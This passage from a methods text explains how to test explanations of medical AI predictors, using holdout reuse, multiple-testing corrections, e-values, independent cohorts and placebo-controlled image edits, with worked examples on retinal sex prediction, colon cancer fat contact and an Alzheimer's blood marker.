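Setting data aside reduces statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose the true gap for the ring is 0.24, the 500 photographs are independent, and the researcher tests only for darker rings in men, at the 5% level.

| Plan | Chance of detecting the ring |
|---|---|
| One planned test on all 500 | 86% |
| One planned test on 400, with 100 used for discovery | 78% |
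| All 14 hypotheses on all 500, dividing 0.05 by 14 | 51% |
| Pass on 100 first, then pass on the other 400 | 26% at most |

Requiring a hypothesis to pass on 100 photographs first lowers the chance of detecting a small real effect much more than leaving those 100 out of the final test does, because such an effect usually fails in so small a sample. Delavari and colleagues deliberately chose a small set so that only the largest effects would pass. They had derived their 14 hypotheses without using any of the 500 photographs, so they could have tested all 14 on the full set, with a correction for multiple tests, and had about twice the chance of finding an effect like the ring. A discovery part is worthwhile when the claims or scoring rules still need work.

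### Looking at held-out data more than once

The temptation to reopen held-out data is strong. Hofman and colleagues had six doctoral students in machine learning use their form to build a model that predicts depression in teenagers, then asked each student what they would do if the test result was disappointing. Three said they would change the model and go back to the test data, even though they had just practised a procedure meant to prevent this.

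A few harmless-looking questions can do a lot of damage. Suppose 25 retinal features have nothing to do with sex, and a lockbox contains 400 photographs. For each feature, a researcher asks only whether it is higher in the men or the women in the lockbox. She then adds the features into one score, counting each in the direction she was told. On average, the score's correlation with sex in those photographs will be

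0.8 × √(25 / 400) = 0.20

where 0.8 is the average size of a random draw from a bell curve, in standard errors. The standard error here is 0.05, so the result is four standard errors from zero and would survive a correction for 25 tests. In new photographs the correlation would be zero on average. The correction fails because the researcher built the final score from the earlier answers.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a reusable holdout to prevent this. The researcher works freely with the training data but can query the held-out data only through a program, which compares the results from the two sets. If the results are close, the program confirms that and reveals nothing else. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, it returns the held-out result with random noise added. In the example, the researcher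 would usually have learned only that the two correlations were close, not the direction of the one in the lockbox.

This protects a number of questions exponential in the number of held-out cases, as long as the researcher does not overfit too often. The number of overfitted hypotheses it permits grows only with the square of the number of cases. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this limit as a weakness and proposes a different procedure for confirming hypotheses before publication. For a few hundred photographs, I would still prefer a lockbox opened once, because a tolerance wide enough to hide chance variation would also hide much of an effect as weak as the ring's.

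### Correcting for a known number of claims

If the list of claims is fixed, the researcher can correct for its length. Delavari and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false claims among those announced. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and calculates

adjusted p = p × number of claims / rank

The ring's p-value was about 0.0078, the third smallest of nine, so its adjusted value was 0.0078 × 9 / 3 = 0.023, and it passed. It would have failed under the stricter rule of dividing 0.05 by nine, which sets the threshold at 0.0056.

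The correction depends on how many measures were carried forward, and the paper is inconsistent about that number. The table for the 100 photographs shows ten measures with p-values below 0.05, but the number given in the text is nine. The text includes vessel coverage of the macula, while the table for the 400 photographs has coverage of the whole retina instead. If macular coverage had gone forward as a tenth measure and failed, the corrected p-values for total vessel length and vessel coverage of the upper outer retina would both have been just above 0.05, leaving three confirmed hypotheses instead of five.

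The p-values match one-sided tests, which detect a difference only in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would also have made the same two findings non-significant. One-sided tests are legitimate if the researcher fixed the direction beforehand. These hypotheses did state a direction, but the article mentions no preregistration that would let a reader check when it was chosen. The ring and the numbers of vessel branches and branching points remain significant with either change.

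### Letting evidence accumulate

A fixed list does not suit a study in which photographs arrive clinic by clinic and each result affects the decision to continue. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated studies of a nonexistent effect. Checking the data up to 100 times and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 produced a false positive in 37.6% of studies, compared with 2.2% for a procedure based on e-values.

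An e-value is a number calculated from the data that is never negative and averages at most 1 if there is no effect. In that case, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20. A researcher can multiply e-values from successive tests, as long as each is valid given what came before, and stop as soon as the product reaches 20. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) explains that the researcher need not plan the stopping point.

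POPPER, a system described by Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, applies this to hypotheses stated in ordinary language. One AI agent designs a test after seeing only the names and descriptions of the columns in a database, and another runs it. The system then converts the p-value to an e-value. The formula that matches the published example is

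e = 0.5 / √p

In that example, the hypothesis is that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein.

| Test | p | e | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZAP70's protein binds to others in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ZAP70's activity rises and falls with that of genes in the pathway | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| Variants that change ZAP70's activity also change the pathway's | No result | 0.5 | 1.33 |
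| Rare variants of ZAP70 are associated with related immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

The published product is 30.78, which implies that the test without a result counted as 0.5. Huang and colleagues accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm, so the product needed to reach only 10. The drawback of this flexibility is that a single test would need a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach 20 by this formula.

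Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on data they had shuffled to remove any real relationship. It raised false alarms in 8% to 10% of cases, compared with 17% to 31% for a traditional way of combining p-values. POPPER multiplies e-values, which is valid only if each test follows from the hypothesis, so another language model screens out irrelevant tests. Without that check, false alarms on one set of hypotheses rose to 34%.

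POPPER tries to refute the claim that there is no relationship, not the hypothesis itself. A high product equally supports every rival hypothesis that predicts the same relationships, and a low product does not refute the hypothesis. Someone using POPPER for the ring would still have to specify the rivals and the result that would refute the hypothesis.

E-values also do not remove the problem of searching in many places, as *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) points out. One remedy is to average the e-values of all the explanations tested. If the best of ten explanations has an e-value of 60 and the rest are near zero, the average is about 6, which is too low to show that any of the ten is right. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) instead uses e-values to limit the share of false findings among many hypotheses, whereas POPPER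 runs many tests of a single hypothesis.

### 183 hypotheses about one network

Automated research increases the number of hypotheses, but it can also keep a complete count of them. In *Multi-Dimensional Spectral Geometry of Biological Knowledge in Single-Cell Transformer Representations*, Kendiukhov (2026) examined scGPT, a network trained on gene activity in single cells. Each of its 12 layers represents a gene as a list of 512 numbers, and Kendiukhov wanted to know whether the arrangement of these lists reflects biology. One AI agent ran experiments while another read the results, proposed hypotheses and decided which to pursue. In 63 rounds they tested 183 hypotheses from 13 families. They dropped a line of inquiry after two negative results in a row. A positive result had to pass at least one permutation test, which compares it with results from randomly shuffled data.

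Some early successes did not survive stricter controls. A claim about the shape of the network's map of genes passed in 11 of 12 layers against simple shuffling, but failed all 24 tests against shuffling that preserved each gene's number of neighbours. A correlation of 0.855 between two properties of the layers fell to −0.045 after controlling for layer depth. Kendiukhov reports these failures, whereas most studies do not report theirs.

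The surviving claims still need a test on unseen data. If all 183 hypotheses were false, about nine would pass at the 5% level by luck, and Kendiukhov acknowledges not correcting for the number of hypotheses. Dividing 0.05 by 183 would lower the threshold to 0.00027, but a permutation test with 1,000 shuffles cannot produce a p-value much below 0.001. Even that correction would be too lenient, because the agent proposing hypotheses had seen the earlier results on the same 195 genes. The repeat runs sampled different cells but used the same network and genes. Setting aside some of the genes at the start would have allowed a cleaner test.

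A rule for discarding failures also does not catch an explanation fitted to a success after the fact. Cells export proteins by a route that begins at the endoplasmic reticulum and does not include mitochondria, but Kendiukhov says the layers retrace that route from mitochondria to the endoplasmic reticulum to the outside of the cell. The signal for proteins outside the cell also did not come last, because it was present in all 12 layers. If someone had written down the textbook order beforehand, these results would have counted against it.

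### Why the order in time should matter

Stating the claim before measuring the ring in a photograph doesn't change how dark the ring is, so philosophers have long argued about whether predicting a result supports a theory more than accommodating it (building the theory to fit a known result).

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), argue that whether the theory or the data came first matters only as a clue to whether the theory is overfitted. Someone who has all the data can fit a theory to its chance features, which they can't do with data they haven't seen. If we can see directly that a theory is not overfitted, the order adds nothing. John Worrall holds that what counts is whether someone used the result to construct the theory. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for over fifty years when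 Einstein explained it in 1915. The oddity still strongly supported general relativity, because the theory had no adjustable number that he could have set to fit it. Photographs from an old archive can therefore test the claim about the ring as well as new ones, provided nobody used them to arrive at it.

In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), Deborah Mayo judges the severity of a test by how likely it was to expose the claim if the claim were false. Delavari's 400 photographs give a gap of 0.24 with a standard error of about 0.1. If the true gap were only 0.1, the test would have given a smaller result about 92% of the time, so the claim that the gap exceeds 0.1 has passed a fairly severe test. For the claim that the gap exceeds 0.2, the probability is only 67%. Both calculations assume that nobody chose the ring because of these photographs. If someone had, the photographs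 would probably have shown a large gap even if there were no real one, and the test would not have been severe.

Some psychologists think preregistration gets too much credit. Aba Szollosi, David Kellen and colleagues, in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020), argue that a strong theory determines its predictions regardless of when they are written down, and that registering an arbitrary guess does not make it a better theory. Mark Rubin, in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?* (2020), argues that readers can judge a claim without preregistration if they have its reasoning, open data and checks showing that other analyses give the same result.

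Registration adds little when a claim leaves no room for choice, as would be the case if another team applied Delavari's published formula to every photograph in an archive. It also can't make a claim testable if no result could contradict it.

Most explanations of superhuman predictors do not follow from a strong theory. For example, no account of the eye implied that men's rings would be darker. Readers then can't tell from the claim how many alternatives the researcher tried, so a dated plan is useful evidence. Open data would help, but the Vancouver photographs in Delavari's study are confidential. Planning ahead seems to make a difference in practice. Patra and Jha cite a comparison in psychology in which the data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of standard articles and 44% of Registered Reports, which journals accept before the results exist. Part of that gap may arise because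 researchers submit riskier hypotheses as Registered Reports.

A registration date proves little if the researcher could have run the test privately beforehand. In studies that use language models to label data, for example, anyone can keep changing the prompt until the desired result appears. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering the whole analysis and running it on the first eligible model released afterwards. On tasks with no real effect, six of the seven set-ups that had produced a false effect with the previous model failed to do so with the new one. Across 20 models, the rule would have blocked about 73% of false effects. Some of these were probably due to chance, since in one task a shift of three percentage points in 100 cases was enough to count as an effect.

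For the ring, the closest equivalent is to register the claim before the clinics take the photographs.

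## Testing the explanation on independent cohorts

Researchers can use photographs from a new clinic to test whether a network still predicts patients' sex accurately, and whether men there have darker rings around the optic disc, as the proposed explanation claims. People often take a good result on the first test as support for the explanation, though that test only measures the network's accuracy.

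### Accuracy and explanation are separate results

To replicate the accuracy, researchers run the frozen predictor on new cases and calculate its AUC. They can test the explanation's claim about the data without the predictor. People score the named feature in the new cases by a fixed rule, and the researchers check whether the scores predict the outcome. The scorers must not know the outcome or the predictor's output. Someone who knows that the network gave a photograph a high male score may see a darker ring in it, and the ring would then seem to predict sex only because the network does.

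| | The feature predicts the outcome | The feature does not |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor is accurate | The feature is a real sign, though the network may get its accuracy from something else | The network uses something else, or the scoring missed what it uses |
| The predictor is not accurate | The feature is a real sign, but the network also needed something the new cohort lacks | Neither holds outside the original data |

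Researchers can also check whether the feature correlates with the predictor's scores in the new cases, though a correlation is only weak evidence that the model uses the feature.

A model's accuracy does not show whether an explanation of its predictions is correct. For example, Pleiades, a model built by the company Prima Mente, detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports a success rate of 89% for early-stage Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, and 97% when the model is combined with protein markers. These figures do not show what in the blood the model responds to.

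### What each kind of new cohort can rule out

A new cohort can rule out a rival explanation only if the pattern that explanation relies on is absent or different in that cohort. The table starts with the easiest kind of cohort to obtain.

| What is new | Rivals it can remove | Rivals that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Patients only | A chance pattern in the original cases | Anything about the site, its machines or its patients |
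| Period | Machines, treatments or procedures the site has since replaced | Local habits that lasted |
| Device | Traces that one make of machine leaves in the image | Who gets examined, and why |
| Site | Local labels, referral habits and mix of patients | Anything that hospitals have in common |
| Definition of the outcome | Mistakes or habits in how one register records it | Anything that affects both versions of the outcome |

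*SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents a tool for detecting shortcuts, lists two that would fare differently in a new hospital. In one dataset, the identity of the scanner predicted hip fractures perfectly. Data from a hospital that used one scanner for every patient would expose that shortcut. Other models used chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung. That shortcut could keep working in almost any hospital, because doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs by inserting drains.

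A new site usually also means new machines, new patients and a different way of recording the outcome. If the feature still predicts the outcome there, that rules out many rival explanations at once. If it doesn't, any of these changes could be the reason, so it helps to have a second cohort that differs from the original in only one respect.

### A network that predicted beer drinking from knees

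Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) deliberately trained a network to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided beer or refried beans, a task that should be impossible. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of joint disease. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an essay on the language people use about AI, describes the accuracy for refried beans as moderate and the accompanying heat maps as spurious.

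According to Dartmouth Health, where the researchers work, such models often relied on differences in X-ray equipment and on markers of the clinical site. The researchers had little success removing these clues, because the models picked up other hidden patterns. A network could even learn the year an X-ray was taken.

An example with invented numbers shows how a site can predict a diet. Suppose two clinics each examine 1,000 people. At the first, 70% avoid refried beans, and at the second, 30% do. A network that recognises only the clinic gives everyone at the first clinic the same high score and everyone at the second the same low one. Take one person who avoids beans and one who eats them:

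AUC = 0.7 × 0.7 + ½ × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.70

The first term is the chance that the avoider comes from the first clinic and the eater from the second. The second is the chance that both come from the same clinic, which is halved because their scores tie.

The model would score 0.70 again on new patients from these two clinics. Someone who saw a heat map highlight the joint and concluded that diet wears down cartilage could present this as a successful replication. But if people who didn't know the patients' diets measured the cartilage, they would find no difference in wear between the diet groups.

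A quick check before looking for a new cohort is to calculate the AUC within each clinic. In the example, it falls to 0.5 in both clinics. The same check works for each machine and each year, but only if someone recorded them. Hill and colleagues' failed attempts to clean the images suggest that a list of such factors will rarely be complete.

### Retinal features in new patients from the same hospital

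Five of Delavari and colleagues' hypotheses held in photographs of new patients. Besides the darker ring and the extra vessel branches, men had more branching points, a greater total length of vessels and more vessel coverage in the upper outer quarter of the retina.

These features only partly match the altered photographs that inspired them. The altered photographs had a sharper optic disc, but neither the sharpness of the disc's edge nor its brightness differed significantly between men and women in the first 100 real photographs. The altered photographs also had thick, vessel-like tubes, but none of the 14 hypotheses was about vessel width, so the confirmed vessel features are related to what the pictures showed but not the same.

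This was also the weakest kind of independence, because the photographs came from the same Vancouver hospital department that had supplied 1,600 of the 4,746 images used to develop the network. If that department's patients or procedures differed between men and women in some way unrelated to sex itself, the difference could have appeared in both sets. The men and women were similar in age, but the data did not include ethnicity. The researchers compared the features with the patients' sex, not with the network's scores, so the five results support only the claim about the data.

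Delavari and colleagues then taught the features to the 26 ophthalmologists who had performed at chance level. The training took about 15 minutes and consisted of a short presentation and 50 practice pairs, with the right answer given after each. The doctors did significantly better afterwards.

The doctors were right 74% of the time during practice, which is puzzling. In the 400 photographs, men and women differed so little in the ring and the number of branches that, if the two features were unrelated, combining them perfectly would identify the man in only about 60% of pairs. The practice pairs may have been unusually clear, or the doctors may have judged the vessels better than the software did. They may also have used the feedback to learn differences that nobody had described to them. A group that practiced without the presentation would have helped to distinguish these explanations,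 but all the doctors got both.

### A tissue sign that pathologists learned from a network

Colon cancer offers a stronger test, at another hospital in another country. *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues, 2021) used slides of tumour tissue to train a network to predict death from the disease. The 3,652 cases came from Graz in Austria and were all stage II or III, meaning the cancer had grown deep into the bowel wall or reached nearby lymph nodes but had not spread to distant organs.

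To explain the network, the researchers used a second one to sort small patches of the slides into 200 groups that looked alike. One group had the highest average risk score, 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next. Its patches showed small clusters of abnormal tumour cells next to fat, so the researchers named the pattern the tumour adipose feature. After some practice, five people recognised it in single patches with 87% to 95.5% accuracy.

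A program then measured how much of the feature each tumour contained. The table gives the AUC for death from the cancer within five years.

| New cases from Graz | Network | Tumour adipose feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,239 cases from the same years as the training data | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 738 cases from later years | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Both the network and the feature still predicted survival in cases from a later period, and the feature alone did nearly as well as the network. The feature also predicted survival when Wulczyn and colleagues looked only at tumours in one depth category. This suggests that fat beside the tumour doesn't just show how deep the tumour has grown, which pathologists already record. They had no cases from another hospital.

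In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023) tested the feature on an independent cohort of 258 patients from Monza, Italy. Two pathologists studied examples of the feature, then examined every tumour slide from these patients under an ordinary microscope without knowing the patients' outcomes. They graded the feature as absent, present in one place, present in several places or widespread, and agreed on the exact grade in 72% of cases before discussing the rest. The researchers had decided beforehand that "several places" and "widespread" would count as having the feature in the main analysis.

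The hazard ratio here is the death rate among patients with the feature divided by the rate among those without it, after adjusting for stage.

| Outcome | Patients counted as having the feature | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause (123 deaths) | Several places or widespread | 1.55 (1.07 to 2.25) |
| Death from any cause | Widespread, compared with absent | 1.87 (1.23 to 2.85) |
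| Death from the cancer (36 deaths) | Several places or widespread | 1.86 (0.95 to 3.62) |
| Death from the cancer | Widespread, compared with absent | 2.29 (1.09 to 4.70) |

The feature passed the planned test for death from any cause, but the planned test for death from the cancer, the outcome the network had learned to predict, was inconclusive. The effect came entirely from the widespread cases. Patients with the feature in one place or in several died at about the same rate as those without it (hazard ratios of 0.91 and 1.00). "Widespread tumour cells next to fat" therefore states the claim better than the original wording. The researchers planned this finer analysis after looking at pilot data from 200 cases, and it is unclear from the article whether those were among the 258. If they were, the result for widespread cases is less independent than it looks.

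Nobody reports running the network in Monza, so the study doesn't show how accurate it would be there. The study doesn't need to show this, because the feature can be a real sign even if the network would have failed on Italian slides.

A group of pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, had meanwhile described a similar sign without using a neural network. They count a tumour as positive if its cells touch fat cells directly, with no scar-like tissue or inflammation in between. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024) reports direct contact in 67% of 175 published patches of the tumour adipose feature and in none of 125 patches without the feature.

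This suggests a narrower rival explanation, that touching fat matters but being near it does not. Among 138 tumours without direct contact, 45 had tumour cells close to fat, and these patients did not have significantly shorter survival than the other 93. Reitsam and colleagues take this as a hint that direct contact matters rather than proximity. It is only a hint, because survival was somewhat shorter in the 45 and the comparison was small.

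There is now much more evidence for direct contact. In *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026) combined results from eight cohorts in Germany, the Netherlands, Finland and the United States. The hazard ratio was 1.77 for death from the cancer (95% interval 1.55 to 2.01) and 1.53 for death from any cause (1.39 to 1.68), and results were consistent across cohorts. The researchers had not registered the review in advance, and they already knew all the studies in it.

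*Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* covers more than 4,000 patients from four cohorts and reports that direct contact is more common in tumours that a network rates as high-risk. Such studies can be counted as replications only after checking that they all describe the same feature. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* describes learned features associated with spread to the lymph nodes at an outside hospital. One of them looks similar to the tumour adipose feature, but when Reitsam's team examined 35 patches of it, only 11 showed direct contact.

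### How many patients a test needs

When the outcome is death, what matters is the number of deaths in the cohort and not the number of patients. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% level, a standard approximation is

deaths needed = 7.85 / (p × (1 − p) × (ln HR)²)

Here p is the share of patients with the feature, HR is the true hazard ratio and ln is the natural logarithm. The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance.

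L'Imperio and colleagues expected a hazard ratio of 2.5 and calculated that they needed at least 250 patients. In their cohort, 36% of patients had the feature by the main definition, so the formula gives

7.85 / (0.36 × 0.64 × 0.916²) = 41 deaths

They had 36 deaths from the cancer, which is close to the number needed. But the assumed effect of 2.5 was optimistic. The table repeats the calculation with 1.77, from the later meta-analysis of a closely related feature, and with a still smaller effect. It assumes that 14% of patients die of the cancer, as in Monza.

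| True hazard ratio | Deaths needed | Patients needed | Chance of detecting it with 36 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 41 | about 290 | 75% |
| 1.77 | 105 | about 750 | 38% |
| 1.3 | 495 | about 3,500 | 11% |

If the true hazard ratio is 1.77, a study like the one in Monza will fail to detect it more than half the time. Studies of rare features need even more deaths. If only 5% of tumours had the feature, detecting a hazard ratio of 1.77 would take about 500 deaths.

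A failure in such a study is therefore weak evidence against the feature. Suppose someone assigns a 50% probability to a hazard ratio of 1.77 and 50% to the feature having no effect. The test passes only if the result is significant and in the expected direction. With 36 deaths, it fails 62% of the time if the hazard ratio is 1.77 and 97.5% of the time if the feature has no effect. By Bayes' rule, a failure lowers the probability that the feature is real from 50% to 39%. With 105 deaths, a failure would lower it to 17%.

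The interval supports the same conclusion without prior odds. For death from the cancer, it ran from 0.95 to 3.62, so the data fit both no effect and a more than threefold increase in the death rate. If the smallest effect that matters is 1.3 and the feature has no effect, the researchers need about 495 deaths for an 80% chance of an interval entirely below 1.3. Refuting a claim can therefore take a much larger cohort than confirming a strong effect.

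### An Alzheimer's marker tested on 25 people

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) describes a test of an explanation in a very small cohort. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, worked with Prima Mente to examine the model Pleiades. The researchers expected Pleiades to rely on methylation, a chemical marking of DNA, because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's disease. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found nine components that accounted for most of the model's performance, all strongly correlated with DNA fragment length.

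They then tested the explanation separately from the model. They calculated 2,478 measures of fragment length in blood samples from 81 people, about half of them with Alzheimer's, and kept the 11 that most consistently helped to identify the patients. They tried a simple formula based on these 11 on 25 people from another cohort, which differed from the first in age and in how doctors had made the diagnosis. They built formulas from other kinds of measures in the same way.

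| Measures used | AUC in the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

This is a real test of the explanation's claim about the data, and fragment length barely passed it. The conclusion that fragment length generalises better than methylation is less secure. The interval for methylation includes 0.78, which is fragment length's AUC. If the errors in the two AUCs were unrelated, the gap of 0.23 would have a standard error of about 0.16, so chance could easily produce it. Both formulas were tested on the same people, so the comparison should be paired, but Goodfire does not report a paired comparison.

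The combined formula failed to detect Parkinson's disease in a third dataset, with an AUC of 0.51. Goodfire reads this as a sign that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's, but the result would also be consistent with a shortcut. For example, staff in both Alzheimer's cohorts could have processed patients' blood later than healthy volunteers', and the delay could have changed the fragments. The formula would then work in both cohorts but fail for Parkinson's if staff there had treated all samples alike. Goodfire warns that fragment length may reflect such a confounder and says that tests in larger cohorts are under way.

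### Confounders that every cohort shares

Testing on larger cohorts will not expose a confounder that is present in all of them. *RoentMod*, which presents a tool for altering chest X-rays, points out that models can estimate age, sex and body size from an image. An enlarged heart is more common in older people, so a model can use signs of age to predict it at any hospital.

A simple case shows why adding cohorts can even make matters worse. Suppose a feature has no link to an outcome except through age. Then, if the relationships are straight lines,

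correlation of feature and outcome = correlation of feature and age × correlation of age and outcome

If those two correlations are 0.5 and 0.4, the feature has a correlation of 0.2 with the outcome in every cohort. One cohort of 400 people gives an interval of about 0.10 to 0.30, and ten such cohorts together give about 0.17 to 0.23. The ten cohorts are very strong evidence that the feature predicts the outcome, which it does. But anyone who takes them as evidence that the feature has its own connection to the outcome will become more confident in a false conclusion as cohorts are added.

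Comparing people of the same age would reveal the problem, because the correlation would disappear. This works for any well-measured confounder. In the colon cancer studies, direct contact with fat was associated with deeper tumours, spread to the lymph nodes and more chemotherapy. The hazard ratios in the meta-analysis are adjusted for various recorded factors, and in one study contact still predicted death when the researchers compared only tumours of similar depth. However, researchers cannot adjust for factors the hospitals did not record, and all the studies were retrospective.

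One such possibility is that some tumours are aggressive for an unknown reason, which makes them more likely both to reach fat and to kill. Another is that the fat itself helps the tumour grow. Both predict the same hazard ratio in every cohort of this kind. Reitsam and Märkl's team mention a kind of experiment that could separate them. In preclinical models of ovarian cancer, blocking a protein that binds fatty acids reduced the amount of tumour.

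## Testing the explanation by intervention

An intervention is a deliberate change to one thing to see what happens to another. Hospital records could not show whether fat beside a colon tumour helps it grow, because nobody had changed the fat in those patients. Someone testing an explanation of a predictor can change the input, such as a photograph of an eye, or what the input records, such as the eye itself. Changing the input tests a different claim from changing what it records.

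### Changing the input or changing the thing itself

Some models recognise a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors insert to treat it. If someone erases the drain from an X-ray and the model's score for a collapsed lung falls, the model uses the drain. This intervention on the input tests the claim about the model. Taking the drain out of the patient would be an intervention on the world, and if a doctor did it too early, the lung might collapse again, even though erasing the drain from the image lowers the score.

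| Predictor | Intervention on the input | Intervention on the world |
|---|---|---|
| Death from colon cancer, from tissue slides | Replace the fat beside the tumour in the image with other tissue | Stop tumour cells in mice from taking up fat |
| Antibiotic activity, from a molecule's structure | Delete a group of atoms from the structure given to the model | Make the molecule without those atoms and put it on bacteria |
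| Protein binding, from a DNA sequence | Change two letters in the file | Change the same two letters in a living cell |

Molecules and DNA offer the clearest tests because researchers can make the same edit in the computer and in the laboratory. Explanations of predictions from photographs are harder to test. A program can darken the ring around the optic disc in a picture, but darkening the ring in a man's eye would not show why men's rings are darker. To find that out, researchers would have to change the supposed cause, such as a hormone.

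### Why an optimised edit cannot confirm an explanation

Suppose a generative model edits a photograph to raise the male score, and people notice that the ring got darker. The higher score doesn't prove that the network uses the ring, because the edit was designed to raise the score.

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes training such a generator for skin images. Training penalised the generator for images that looked unreal, missed the target score or strayed from the original photograph, with weights of 1, 1 and 3. The researchers then discarded every pair of edited images that did not fall on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold, so every remaining pair had the intended scores, whatever the classifier was using.

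Bayes' rule shows why the rise is no evidence for the ring. The score would rise if the network used the ring, the vessels or something nobody noticed, so

odds after the edit = odds before × (1 / 1)

If the generator darkened the ring and widened the vessels together, both explanations fit the higher score, just as they did when every dark ring came with wide vessels. A photograph with only the ring darkened would distinguish between the explanations, but the generator did not make one.

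Edited images are still a good source of candidate explanations, especially if the generator leaves irrelevant features alone. DeGrave and colleagues adapted a method that also pushed each edited image to resemble real images with the target score, which could introduce features that the classifier ignores. They removed that pressure and required only that the image look real.

The same problem can arise with DNA. In *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* (2026), researchers simulated switching off short DNA patterns by replacing each letter with the one the model's own scores rated most neutral. This is a reasonable way to measure how much the model relies on a pattern, but it is a weak check on the scores because they determined the edit. Replacing the pattern with random letters would make the check more independent.

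### A test that the explanation can fail

Suppose someone claims that a network gives a higher male score when the ring is darker. A fair test could go as follows.

1. Choose the edit. A program darkens the ring by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about one standard deviation in Delavari's photographs. The program does not use the network, and nobody adjusts it after seeing a score.
2. Choose the placebo edits. The program darkens a patch of equal area elsewhere on the retina by the same amount. It also saves a version with no darkening, in case the software itself leaves traces.
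3. Write down the expected change. The ring edit should raise the male score by at least 0.03 more than the patch edit does. The claim is wrong if the 95% confidence interval for this difference lies entirely below 0.03.
4. Take 400 photographs of 400 people from the lockbox, none of which helped anyone to find the explanation.
5. Check the edits before running the network. People who do not know the purpose try to tell edited photographs from real ones, and a program checks that the vessels and the disc have not changed.
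6. Run the frozen network on every version, and subtract the patch effect from the ring effect in each photograph.

The table shows invented results for two networks. The differences between ring and patch have a standard deviation of 0.10 across photographs, so the standard error is 0.10 / √400 = 0.005.

| Average change in the male score | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| No darkening | +0.002 | +0.002 |
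| Patch darkened | +0.042 | +0.004 |
| Ring darkened | +0.050 | +0.050 |
| Ring minus patch (95% interval) | 0.008 (−0.002 to 0.018) | 0.046 (0.036 to 0.056) |

Without the placebo, the two networks would look the same. Network A responds to darkness almost anywhere, so the claim is wrong for it, while network B passes the test.

Even for network B, the ring may explain very little. Men's rings were 0.013 darker than women's on average. If the effect is proportional, that difference adds 0.046 × 0.013 / 0.05 = 0.012 to the average man's score. If the network gives men an average score of 0.9 and women 0.1, the ring accounts for 1.5% of the 0.8 gap.

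### What can spoil an edit

An edit can change more than the intended feature. Darkening the ring also makes the pale disc stand out more, so network B might be responding to the contrast at the disc's edge. The researchers could darken the disc by the same amount to restore the contrast. If the male score then returns to its old value, the contrast explanation becomes more likely.

An edit can also produce an image unlike any in the network's training data, and the network's response to such an image is a poor guide to its behavior on ordinary ones. For example, blacking out everything except the lungs in a chest X-ray leaves hard edges that no real X-ray has. A placebo edit helps only if it is equally unnatural, such as blacking out an area of the same size and shape elsewhere in the image.

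Redundant signals cause the opposite error by hiding a feature that the network does use. Suppose a photograph scores 0.80, and still scores 0.78 if someone neutralises either the ring or the vessels, but scores 0.40 if they neutralise both. Each feature looks unimportant when edited alone because the other is enough to keep the score high. A null result from editing only the ring is therefore evidence that the network doesn't need the ring, but the network could still use it. Editing features in combination would reveal this, but ten features have 1,023 possible combinations, so researchers have to choose which to try.

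### Skin classifiers and a pink tint

DeGrave and colleagues audited five programs that distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless marks that resemble it. Two came from phone apps and three from academic research or a competition. None did well on the only set of images known to be new to all five, so they are not superhuman predictors, but the same tests would apply to a program that was.

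The researchers trained ten generators, one for each program on each of two image collections. For each program, they made two versions of each of 192 photographs, one that scored as benign and one that scored as malignant. Two dermatologists independently compared the pairs in random order, without knowing which version was which, and recorded every difference they saw.

For all five programs, the most common difference was how dark the mark was. The malignant version nearly always had the darker mark, as a dermatologist would expect. But the dermatologists also recorded differences in the surrounding skin, including hair, texture and a pink tint. The researchers found no literature showing that doctors commonly use such features as signs. For one program, the tint differed in 42% of pairs from one collection.

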